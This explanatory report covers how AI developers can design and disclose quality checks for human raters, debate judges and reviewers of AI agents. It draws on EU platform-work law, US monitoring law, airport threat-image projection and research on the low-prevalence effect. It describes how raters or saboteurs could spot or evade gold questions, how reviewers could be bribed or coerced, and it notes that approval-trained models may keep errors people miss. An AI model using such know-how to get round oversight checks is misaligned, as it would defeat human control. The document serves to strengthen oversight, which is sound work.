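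Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an employer's secret surveillance of its staff. A supermarket near Barcelona had lost about €82,000 in five months. The manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. The hidden cameras recorded staff stealing goods and helping customers to steal. The supermarket dismissed 14 people, and five of them took the case to the court.

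The court listed six things that national courts should weigh:

- whether the employer told workers about the monitoring beforehand
- how intrusive it was
- how good the employer's reasons were
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the workers as a result
- what safeguards they had, such as a way to complain

The supermarket failed on the first but did well on several others. The cameras covered an area open to the public and ran for only ten days, and only three people saw the recordings before the workers learned of them. The losses suggested that several employees were stealing together, so telling any of them might have defeated the purpose of the cameras. The court found no violation, though a smaller panel of its judges had found one in 2018.

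Under the judgment, employers must still normally inform people of monitoring clearly and in advance, "even if only in a general manner". Only an "overriding requirement" to protect important interests can justify saying nothing, and a slight suspicion of wrongdoing isn't enough. The supermarket may also have broken Spanish data protection law, which required it to inform staff. A Spanish court had noted that the supermarket could be penalised for this even though the dismissals were valid.

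This reasoning favours partly disclosed checks, since a developer can announce that it checks raters' work and still keep the gold questions secret. It gives little support to secretly logging what 500 raters do all year in case some are careless. If a developer had found, for example, that a dozen accounts were reversing labels about computer security in the same way, it could argue more convincingly for a short period of hidden logging, limited to those accounts and to the labelling website. But many raters work at home, where people can expect more privacy than at a supermarket till.

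The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar approach. Mondaq's *Installing hidden CCTV leading to workplace dismissals did not violate employees' rights* describes the regulator's older guidance, under which employers could covertly record employees only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct. The regulator kept that position in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, so ordinary carelessness is unlikely to justify covert monitoring. It also expects senior managers to authorise covert monitoring and the employer to assess the risks first.

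### Does the Platform Work Directive cover labelling?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has much more detailed rules. Its definition of a platform covers more than the delivery and taxi work that most news coverage of it is about. A company counts if it organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. The preamble includes "microwork or crowdwork platforms" as one type and gives tagging as an example of their work.

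A site like Outlier, which gives tasks to freelancers and monitors them with software, therefore probably counts. A platform can be its own customer, so the rules might still apply to a developer that runs its own crowdsourcing site. A website that only advertises jobs doesn't count. Prolific is harder to classify. It matches people with paid tasks, but many are research studies, and taking part in a study may not be work.

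The rules on automated monitoring protect freelancers as well as employees, and they apply wherever the platform is based, as long as the person works in the EU. EU countries must also ensure that people hired through a subcontractor get the same protection. AI developers often hire raters this way, through labelling companies, as Meta did for Community Alignment.

The Directive defines automated monitoring systems as electronic systems that monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work, or help to do so. Software that scores gold questions easily fits this definition. The next table compares what Article 9 requires with the five things a developer can disclose about a check.

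| What a platform could disclose | Does the Directive require it? |
|---|---|
| That checks exist | Yes |
| What form they take | Yes, in general terms: what kinds of data and activity the system monitors, why and how |
| How often they occur | Not expressly, but workers can ask for detailed information about the system |
| Which items they are | Not expressly, and the categories in Article 9 don't seem to extend that far |
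| What follows from failing | Yes, including the grounds for refusing payment or closing an account |

Platforms must also disclose the main factors in automated decisions and the weight of each. A platform that removes people mainly because of their gold scores would have to say so. It is less clear whether it must give the exact pass mark, and courts have not yet had time to decide.

Workers must get this information in writing by their first working day, and again before any change that affects how the platform monitors them. Applicants must get it before selection starts, so a platform couldn't secretly include automatically scored gold questions in an entry test. Workers' representatives receive a fuller version before the platform starts using a system.

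### Checks that disclosure can't make lawful

The Directive bans some kinds of automated monitoring even if the platform announces them. A platform's automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work. Screen-recording software that kept running after a rater had logged off would break this rule.

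Platforms also can't use these systems to infer workers' political opinions, which makes it harder to look for saboteurs. A developer that wanted to catch someone falsifying labels about one politician might give each rater several gold questions about that politician and score those questions separately. It would have to take care that the software was finding false labels and not sorting raters by their politics.

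Platforms also can't identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. They can still compare a rater's face with an earlier photo of the same rater, if data protection law allows it. But searching all accounts for the same face, to find people with several accounts, would probably be illegal. Searching for the same typing pattern could be too, since the European Union lists keystrokes among the features that may identify a person.

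Workers' agreement doesn't solve these problems. According to the Directive's preamble, platforms shouldn't rely on consent as their legal ground for using personal data, because platform workers often can't refuse without harming their relationship with the platform. Scale AI has defended its monitoring on Outlier partly by saying that contributors agree to it. Under the Directive, that agreement wouldn't be a sufficient legal ground by itself, though a company may have others.

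The Directive could also make gold questions leak faster. Countries must ensure that platforms give workers a way to contact each other privately, and platforms may not monitor what they say there. Raters could use this channel to organise for better pay or to compare suspected gold questions. Because the platform couldn't read the messages to find out who was sharing gold questions, it would have to replace the questions more often.

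### What happens when someone fails?

Under the Directive, software can flag a rater, but a person must decide to suspend them or close their account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also give written reasons when an automated system has helped it decide not to pay for work. If the rater asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written answer within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the rater's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

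These rights matter because gold questions also catch careful people, especially when a platform judges someone on only a few of them.

A precise answer might reveal some gold questions. If one of the 500 raters loses their work after missing more than ten checks, a reply listing every mistake would reveal at least 11 gold questions. The Directive doesn't clearly require such a list, and the platform could have a second person review the answers and explain the result in general terms. In a court case, judges can order a platform to hand over confidential evidence, but they must have effective ways to protect it.

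Heavy checking can also affect whether a freelancer is legally an employee. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Automated monitoring is one of the facts courts can consider. A labelling company that tracks its freelancers' every click and punishes every mistake may therefore strengthen their claim to sick pay and a minimum wage.

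### Which countries have acted?

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the Directive.

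France was still drafting its law to implement the EU Platform Work Directive, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). In September, the chamber that represents Germany's states had asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech Republic expected the main provisions of its new law to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

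The delays matter because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country has put it into national law. If Meta's labelling company repeated the Community Alignment project today, and if it counts as a platform, its Italian raters would have the new rights but its French raters wouldn't yet.

The GDPR still covers workers in the other countries, and regulators can impose large fines under existing law. The Netherlands had missed the Directive's deadline, but Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers. Companies that break the Directive's rules on automated monitoring can be fined up to the GDPR's maximum, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

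### How much do American companies have to disclose?

No federal law generally requires American companies to tell workers that they monitor them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits the interception of messages and calls, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. Three states have laws specifically about notice of electronic monitoring:

| State | What employers must do | Important limit |
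|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of monitoring they may use | Covers monitoring on the employer's premises, with an exception for some suspected misconduct |
| Delaware | Give notice every day, or once if the employee acknowledges it, before monitoring phone, email or internet use | Covers only those communications |
| New York | Give new employees written notice that they monitor phone, email or internet use, and get an acknowledgement | Covers only those communications |

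These laws probably don't cover gold questions, because scoring an answer means examining finished work rather than intercepting communications. They also protect employees, but many raters are independent contractors. Connecticut's law would exclude a person labelling chatbot answers there both because they are a freelancer and because they work at home. The penalties are also small. In New York, the maximum for a first offence is $500.

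California goes further. Since 2020, its consumer privacy law has required larger businesses to tell employees and contractors what kinds of personal information they collect and why. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a separate notice when software replaces human judgement in important decisions about people's work, such as dismissal. Businesses already using such software have until January 2027 to comply.

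In most other states, a rater who loses access to a platform may never learn why. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey didn't focus on AI raters, and people who had lost their accounts may have been more willing to answer it. But it suggests that automated systems often deactivate workers who did nothing wrong.

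### What do Prolific and Mechanical Turk allow?

A platform's own rules can protect workers where the law doesn't. Under the policy Prolific had published by 2025, researchers could reject someone's work for failing either of two kinds of attention check: an instruction to answer in a particular way, or an absurd statement that nobody should agree with. In studies of five minutes or longer, a person had to fail at least two checks before the researcher could refuse to pay. Failing a test of whether they had understood the instructions wasn't a valid reason for rejection.

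Ordinary gold questions fit neither category, because they test judgement as well as attention. Under these rules, a developer using Prolific could leave out the labels of a rater who missed too many gold questions, but it would still have to pay the rater for that work.

Amazon Mechanical Turk leaves much more to the customer, who can reject work that isn't reasonably satisfactory. Customers must send the worker a message when they reject work, but Amazon sets no comparable list of fair checks or minimum number of failures. A worker who misses a single gold question could therefore lose the payment and end up with a lower approval rate. Platforms often revise these policies, so customers should read the current version before they reject any work.

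### The rules applied to 500 raters

Suppose the developer hires its 500 raters through a labelling platform and is choosing between three programmes. In the first, it announces the checks and penalties but keeps the gold questions secret. In the second, it uses the same gold questions without mentioning them anywhere. In the third, it secretly logs what raters type, paste and open while they work. This is the likely legal position:

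| Where the raters work | Announced checks, secret gold questions | Unannounced gold questions | Secret activity logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Germany | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful, except perhaps in a narrow investigation |
| United Kingdom | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful, except in exceptional cases |
| California | Lawful | Larger businesses probably need to give a general notice | Larger businesses need to give notice |
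| New York | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful for employees if it covers email or internet use; often lawful for contractors |
| Most other US states | Lawful | Lawful | Often lawful on the labelling website |

"Probably unlawful" in the second column applies if the developer tells raters nothing about assessing their work. If the developer states in its privacy notice that it scores their answers to measure quality, unannounced gold questions could be lawful in Germany and the UK, even though few raters would notice that statement.

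The last column depends on where the logging happens. A company that records clicks on its own website is much safer legally than one that secretly watches everything on a rater's computer. The second could break US hacking or wiretapping laws and capture private messages like those in Bărbulescu's case.

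## Which parts of a check should an oversight pipeline disclose, and which should it keep secret?

A developer should tell supervisors that it checks their work, roughly how and how often it does so, and what happens to people who fail. It should keep secret which items are checks until the supervisor has judged them. Partly disclosed checks like this work well for ordinary raters but are harder to run on difficult tasks, because developers have few gold questions for those tasks.

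### What to tell each group

The table covers three groups: raters who compare everyday chatbot answers, experts who judge debates between AI models, and reviewers who look for an occasional dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones.

| | Ordinary raters | Expert debate judges | Reviewers of rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| That checks exist | Tell them | Tell them | Tell them |
| What form they take | Name all the general types | Say that some debates have known answers | Say that some failures are planted, and list every kind to look for |
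| How often they occur | Give a minimum rate | Give the odds, not the number | Give the rate |
| Which items they are | Secret, but reveal some afterwards | Secret until the developer retires the item | Secret until the reviewer decides, then reveal at once |
| What follows from failing | Tell them, including any pass mark that affects pay | Tell them; use results mainly for training and weighting | Tell them; retrain people before removing them |

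The easiest decision is to tell people that checks exist. The call-centre experiment showed that checks nobody knows about don't deter cheating, and European law generally requires some notice. Warnings have a mixed record of making people more careful, but a general warning doesn't reveal which items are being checked.

A developer should choose carefully which kinds of checks to disclose, because raters may prepare for whichever ones it mentions. If it mentions only gold questions, raters may look out for obvious ones. It would do better to mention gold questions, repeated items and audits together, so that working carefully is the simplest way to pass them all. It can also say that it checks for chatbot use without explaining how, since anyone who knows about hidden text can delete it.

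Announcing how often checks occur helps if people would otherwise guess too low. The developer should tell debate judges the odds that a debate is a check, such as one in eight, rather than the exact number of checks, because a judge who knows the number can relax once she thinks she has spotted them all.

Secrecy is most valuable for the test items. If a saboteur recognises 80% of the checks, the developer needs five times as many. Revealing an item afterwards can teach people something, but the item can't then be reused. A question about the capital of Australia is easy to replace, but a debate that took two experts a week to prepare is not. Planted failures have to be removed before they do harm, so the reviewer may as well learn about them immediately.

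People who can lose money for failing a check should know the rule in advance. Debate judges and reviewers will mostly fail through honest mistakes, and fining an expert for a wrong verdict would encourage her to guess what the answer key says. The developer could instead give more weight to the verdicts of judges who do well on the checks.

### The best cases for full secrecy and full openness

Full secrecy shows most accurately how people normally work. In the São Paulo intensive care unit, for example, sensors recorded far less hand cleaning when no observer was there. Secrecy also gives a hostile supervisor no reason to look for checks. If a developer suspects that the people behind a dozen accounts are working together, announcing an investigation would let them stop before they were caught.

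But a secret shared by 500 raters doesn't last, and they could stop trusting the developer when they discover it. Secrecy therefore suits a short investigation of a specific suspicion, where the law allows one, better than everyday quality control.

Full openness is best when knowing about a check doesn't help anyone evade it. If two people judge every item separately and a third settles their disagreements, the developer can publish the whole scheme except who works with whom. Openness also suits practice sessions, where the aim is to learn. Full openness fails when the developer can check only some of the work, because lazy raters would know which part is checked and do only that part properly.

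Partial disclosure keeps the deterrent effect of openness and most of the detecting power of secrecy, but it works only if people don't recognise the check items.

### Safe when everything but the key is known

Cryptographers faced a similar choice. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Armies can't keep a whole system secret for long, but they can change a key quickly.

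The list of check items is the part of a quality check that should stay secret. A developer can test its scheme by imagining that a rater posts the instructions, the check rate and the scoring software online, and asking whether the checks would still work. A random audit would still work if the developer chooses which labels to audit after the rater submits them, because there is no list to leak. Hidden text meant to catch raters who use chatbots would fail, and so would published attention checks.

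Gold questions work only partly as a secret key. They are hard to replace, since each one needs a known answer, and they become less useful as raters see them. A random number is enough for a good cipher key, but a good gold question also has to look like ordinary work, because raters can sometimes recognise one by its appearance even if nothing has leaked.

### When nobody knows the right answer

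The hardest work has the fewest gold questions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the safety of the next.

A developer that uses only gold questions with certain answers will mostly choose easy ones. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If all the gold questions are easy but 80% of the real work is hard, the judge will score 98% on the checks and be right on about 68% of the work. Hiding the checks better wouldn't close this gap, because the judge isn't cheating.

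Bowkis and colleagues point out that a model trained on human approval will tend to keep the mistakes people don't notice. It may also make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers aren't used to looking for. Gold questions based on human errors, or on an older model's errors, may therefore be too easy.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of hard questions with known answers. One is tasks that a specialist can judge but the supervisor can't. For example, a debate judge with no training in physics could hear two models argue about a physics problem that a physicist has already solved. The other is research whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. They propose both for testing models and methods of oversight, but a developer could also use them to test judges. The judge mustn't be able to look up the answers, so the developer would have to keep these items secret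 and replace them as the results became well known.

The developer should have the dishonest side of a gold debate argue as well as it can, because a known answer doesn't make the test hard enough by itself. AISI notes that in earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest ones could win with ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. If the dishonest side argues clumsily, the gold debate won't show whether judges fall for these tactics.

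In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) measure a model's accuracy when no single expert knows the answer but each can rule out an option. Suppose a question has four possible diagnoses, each from a different medical specialty. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis from that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers can eliminate that diagnosis.

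A wrong answer from the model will land on the ruled-out option about one time in three. So if the model chooses ruled-out options 5% of the time, it must be wrong about 15% of the time. In general, with *K* options,

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option − (*K* − 2)

Here the estimate is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. At that level of accuracy, the method needs about 3.4 times as many partial labels as ordinary ones to be equally precise. The specialists also have to be reliable, because if the option they ruled out was correct in 2% of cases, the estimate would fall from 85% to about 80%.

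Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama designed this formula for models, but it should also work for a human judge who chooses among the options. The judge could know everything about the method except which option the specialist had ruled out.

### Checks that need little secrecy

Developers can also use checks that need no answer key. All of these can be announced, but each has its own way of failing.

A developer can tell raters that some items will appear twice. It only has to hide which items are repeats, for example by waiting a few days and swapping the order of the answers. Repeated items catch random clicking but not a rater who always prefers the longer answer, and they can penalise honest people with unsettled opinions. They also work poorly for debates, since a judge who has spent two hours on one will remember it.

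In an overlap check, two reviewers judge the same item without seeing each other's answers. Reviewers don't need to know which items overlap, and if every item does, there is nothing to keep secret. The check works best when reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9%. But if 20% of flaws are invisible to every human reviewer and their other mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 21%, and adding reviewers can't bring that below 20%.

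Agreement among experts can therefore be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it despite a lack of evidence. A developer who used their consensus as an answer key would have marked the sceptics as careless.

A colleague can sometimes check a reviewer's written reasons even when they can't check the verdict. If the reviewer writes that a program sends passwords to an outside server, and names the line, the colleague can read that line. An approval is much harder to justify, because "I found nothing wrong" gives the colleague nothing specific to check. A developer could ask reviewers to list what they examined and what they couldn't follow. But a chatbot can write a plausible list, so auditors would need to ask some reviewers about theirs in person.

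**Peer prediction** is a family of payment schemes that reward people for agreeing with others in a way meant to encourage honest effort. In one version, a rater earns points for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer on the same item, minus points for how often their answers match on different items. The subtraction removes credit for agreement unrelated to the content.

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and each of two careful raters picks the better one 80% of the time. Their choices match 68% of the time when they rate the same item (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time when they rate different items. The difference gives each rater an average score of 18 points per 100 items. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer matches a careful rater 50% of the time in both cases and scores zero on average.

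The developer can publish this formula, but must keep secret who is paired with whom, or friends could agree on their answers in advance. People can also coordinate without talking. If both raters always pick the longer answer, they agree on every shared item and score 50, nearly three times as much as the careful pair. The same could happen if they use the same chatbot. Peer prediction is therefore risky on hard tasks, where such shortcuts are most tempting.

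A developer who plants an error in a long proof by changing a plus sign to a minus sign knows that the line is now wrong, even without knowing whether the original proof was correct. This makes planted errors especially useful for checking reviewers on hard tasks. Planted errors can still be a poor test if they look artificial or if the model's own errors are subtler. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors that the second team missed would be good ones to plant later.

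### AISI's questions about human error

Disclosure isn't on the list of questions that AISI wants researchers to answer about human error. It asks, among other things:

- whether a developer should give more weight to raters who are confident, or to raters whose confidence is usually justified
- whether pooling several people's ratings helps, and whether they should discuss them first
- how much time people should spend on each judgement
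- whether people can judge an AI model's trustworthiness from its tone, as they do with human experts
- whether questioning the model helps, and which questions work best
- whether people ignore advice from weaker AI models or rely on it too much
- whether people can tell who is right when one copy of a model criticises another

Several of these methods would affect what a developer has to keep secret. Raters who discuss their answers can identify gold questions together, and their agreement no longer counts as independent evidence, so they should record a private judgement before the discussion. Weighting raters by confidence would let a saboteur easily gain influence by claiming to be certain. Secret gold questions could limit this by showing whose confidence is justified, though a patient saboteur might answer them honestly.

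### Reviewers who watch for rare failures

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. Real failures may make up far less than 1% of what a reviewer of AI agents sees.

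When targets are rare, people's willingness to report them seems to change more than their ability to detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. It is as if a reviewer who normally reports anything with a suspicion score above 5 out of 10 started waiting for an 8. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

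People miss targets more often when those targets are rare, and the obvious remedies for this low-prevalence effect mostly fail. In experiments reviewed by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but the effect was just as large. So telling reviewers they are being watched may make them try harder without solving this problem.

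Planting extra targets works better. In one of Becker and colleagues' own experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 displays that all contained a target, usually the same letter, and measured how well people did on the ordinary displays:

| Target | Found without planted displays | Found with planted displays |
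|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of planted displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of planted displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the gain for the frequently planted letter was statistically significant. In another experiment, there was no gain for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people first looked at shapes that resembled the target they had seen planted most often.

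A developer that plants only leaked passwords may therefore get reviewers who are excellent at spotting leaked passwords but not other failures. It should plant every kind of failure it worries about and tell reviewers the full list, without saying which kinds it plants most. Planted displays made up a quarter of the work in this experiment, and it is unclear whether 5% would be enough.

Letters are also much simpler than computer code, and the researchers saw almost no false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier baggage-search experiment in which, of the remedies tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there. If reviewers can pause an AI agent, each false alarm holds up legitimate work.

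Having two people review the same work is a serious alternative to planting errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. It also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer targets when each looked for a different type. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of the work and, unlike planted errors, doesn't reveal how many failures both people missed.

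### How airports do it

Airports already use partly disclosed checks on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Security officers know that this happens but not when. According to *Covert Testing*, a public web page by the US Transportation Security Administration archived in 2012, a false image can appear in any carry-on bag at any time. The agency had tens of thousands of images and regularly added new ones. It also sent people through checkpoints with fake bombs and told local managers only after the testing had begun.

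When an officer spots a false image, the system immediately reveals that it was false. The false images are meant to keep officers alert, and Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. The airports may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments. Screeners also said the system made their job more engaging.

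The images also let airports measure what share of threats screeners catch, which they otherwise couldn't. Suppose an AI developer's reviewers examine 10,000 actions by AI agents, 10 of which are dangerous, and catch 7. The developer may never learn about the other 3. If it also plants 500 dangerous actions and the reviewers catch 350, it knows that they catch about 70% of the planted kind, give or take 4 percentage points. But that figure holds only while the planting continues, because planted cases make people more alert.

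It also holds only if the planted cases look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images. They thought 34% had visible faults, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags.

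Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the false images. If looking odd gave away every odd-looking image, they detected only about 82% of the realistic ones. A developer could run a similar test by asking reviewers to guess which failures in a set were planted.

Airports in the EU use the results mainly to decide who needs help. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, many require screeners with low detection rates to take more training and pass a test before returning to work. The same rule would make sense for people who review AI output, since they may miss a planted error because it was hard to spot.

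Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "nothing there" was larger in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Visible gold items that are mostly harmless could have the same effect on reviewers. A developer should reveal the planted failures, especially the missed ones, and say little about the rest. Becker and colleagues found that planting helped even without feedback, but they still recommend feedback because it ensures that people see what they missed.

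Planting real errors can raise people's expectations of finding errors without lying to them. Some researchers have instead told people, falsely, that they had missed targets. Caruso and colleagues report that this also made people readier to report rare targets, but too ready in a mammogram task.

With 500 planted failures and 10 real ones, about 98% of the failures that reviewers find will be planted, and reviewers might start to treat every failure as a test. The system should therefore block each flagged action before revealing whether it was planted.

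### Bribery, threats and stolen accounts

Planted errors help supervisors who want to find failures, but some may not want to, and others may be impostors. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyse human oversight as if it were a computer system under attack. They say a supervisor needs an understanding of the AI system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. They ask how an attacker could take each of these away.

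| Threat | Example | Defence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | A fake email from IT support tricks a reviewer into giving up a password | Training to spot such tricks, encryption, software that detects intruders |
| Bribery | An outsider pays a reviewer to approve a forbidden operation | Anti-bribery training, rules on conflicts of interest, a duty to disclose them |
| Coercion | Somebody threatens a reviewer | Practice in responding to threats, a procedure for reporting them, secure whistleblowing channels |
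| Hired saboteur | Somebody takes the job in order to do damage | Mainly the same rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure |

Most of these defences have to be public. A reviewer can't report a threat through a channel she has never heard of. The developer can tell staff that it monitors their accounts but keep secret exactly what its intrusion software looks for.

Ditz and colleagues also warn that a bribed or coerced supervisor who can edit the system's records could hide what they did. Reviewers should therefore not be able to change the logs of their own decisions.

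The defence against hired saboteurs is the weakest, since a person who has joined to do damage will lie on a disclosure form. Oversight pipelines could again borrow from aviation. The EU security rules adopted in 2015 require a background check for people hired to screen passengers and bags in restricted areas. It covers their identity, five years of criminal records in every country where they have lived, and five years of jobs and education, including any gap of more than 28 days. They must pass it before any training that gives them access to non-public information, and repeat it at least every five years.

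This would be expensive for thousands of raters who each supply a few labels, but reasonable for a small team that can approve dangerous actions. It wouldn't catch a saboteur with a clean record, so the developer should also require two randomly assigned people to approve the most dangerous actions. An attacker would then have to corrupt both, without knowing in advance who they would be.

### Who checks the people with the answer key?

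Keeping the check items secret gives power to whoever knows them. An employee with the full list of gold questions could sell it to raters, warn a friend, or choose easy questions to make the project look good. The developer can reduce this risk by having software draw the items at random, giving each employee access to only part of the list, and recording who opens it.

Covert tests can overstate performance even when the testers are honest. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the TSA discovered in 2015 that one of its own covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably higher than officers' real performance. The agency hired a contractor to run independent tests. GAO also found that some airports hadn't reported their threat image results in every year from 2009 to 2014, so the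 data couldn't be used to describe national trends.

GAO and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, both outside the TSA, also run covert tests at American airports. An AI developer could similarly let an outside auditor plant some of the errors and receive the results directly. The auditor would need access to confidential work, but the developer's staff wouldn't know which errors to expect.

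The answer key can also be wrong, particularly on hard tasks. Two experts should write each answer separately, and supervisors should be able to appeal. A rater who misses a gold question that nearly everyone else gets right probably made a mistake, but if most of the raters with good records miss the same question, the developer should suspect its own answer first.
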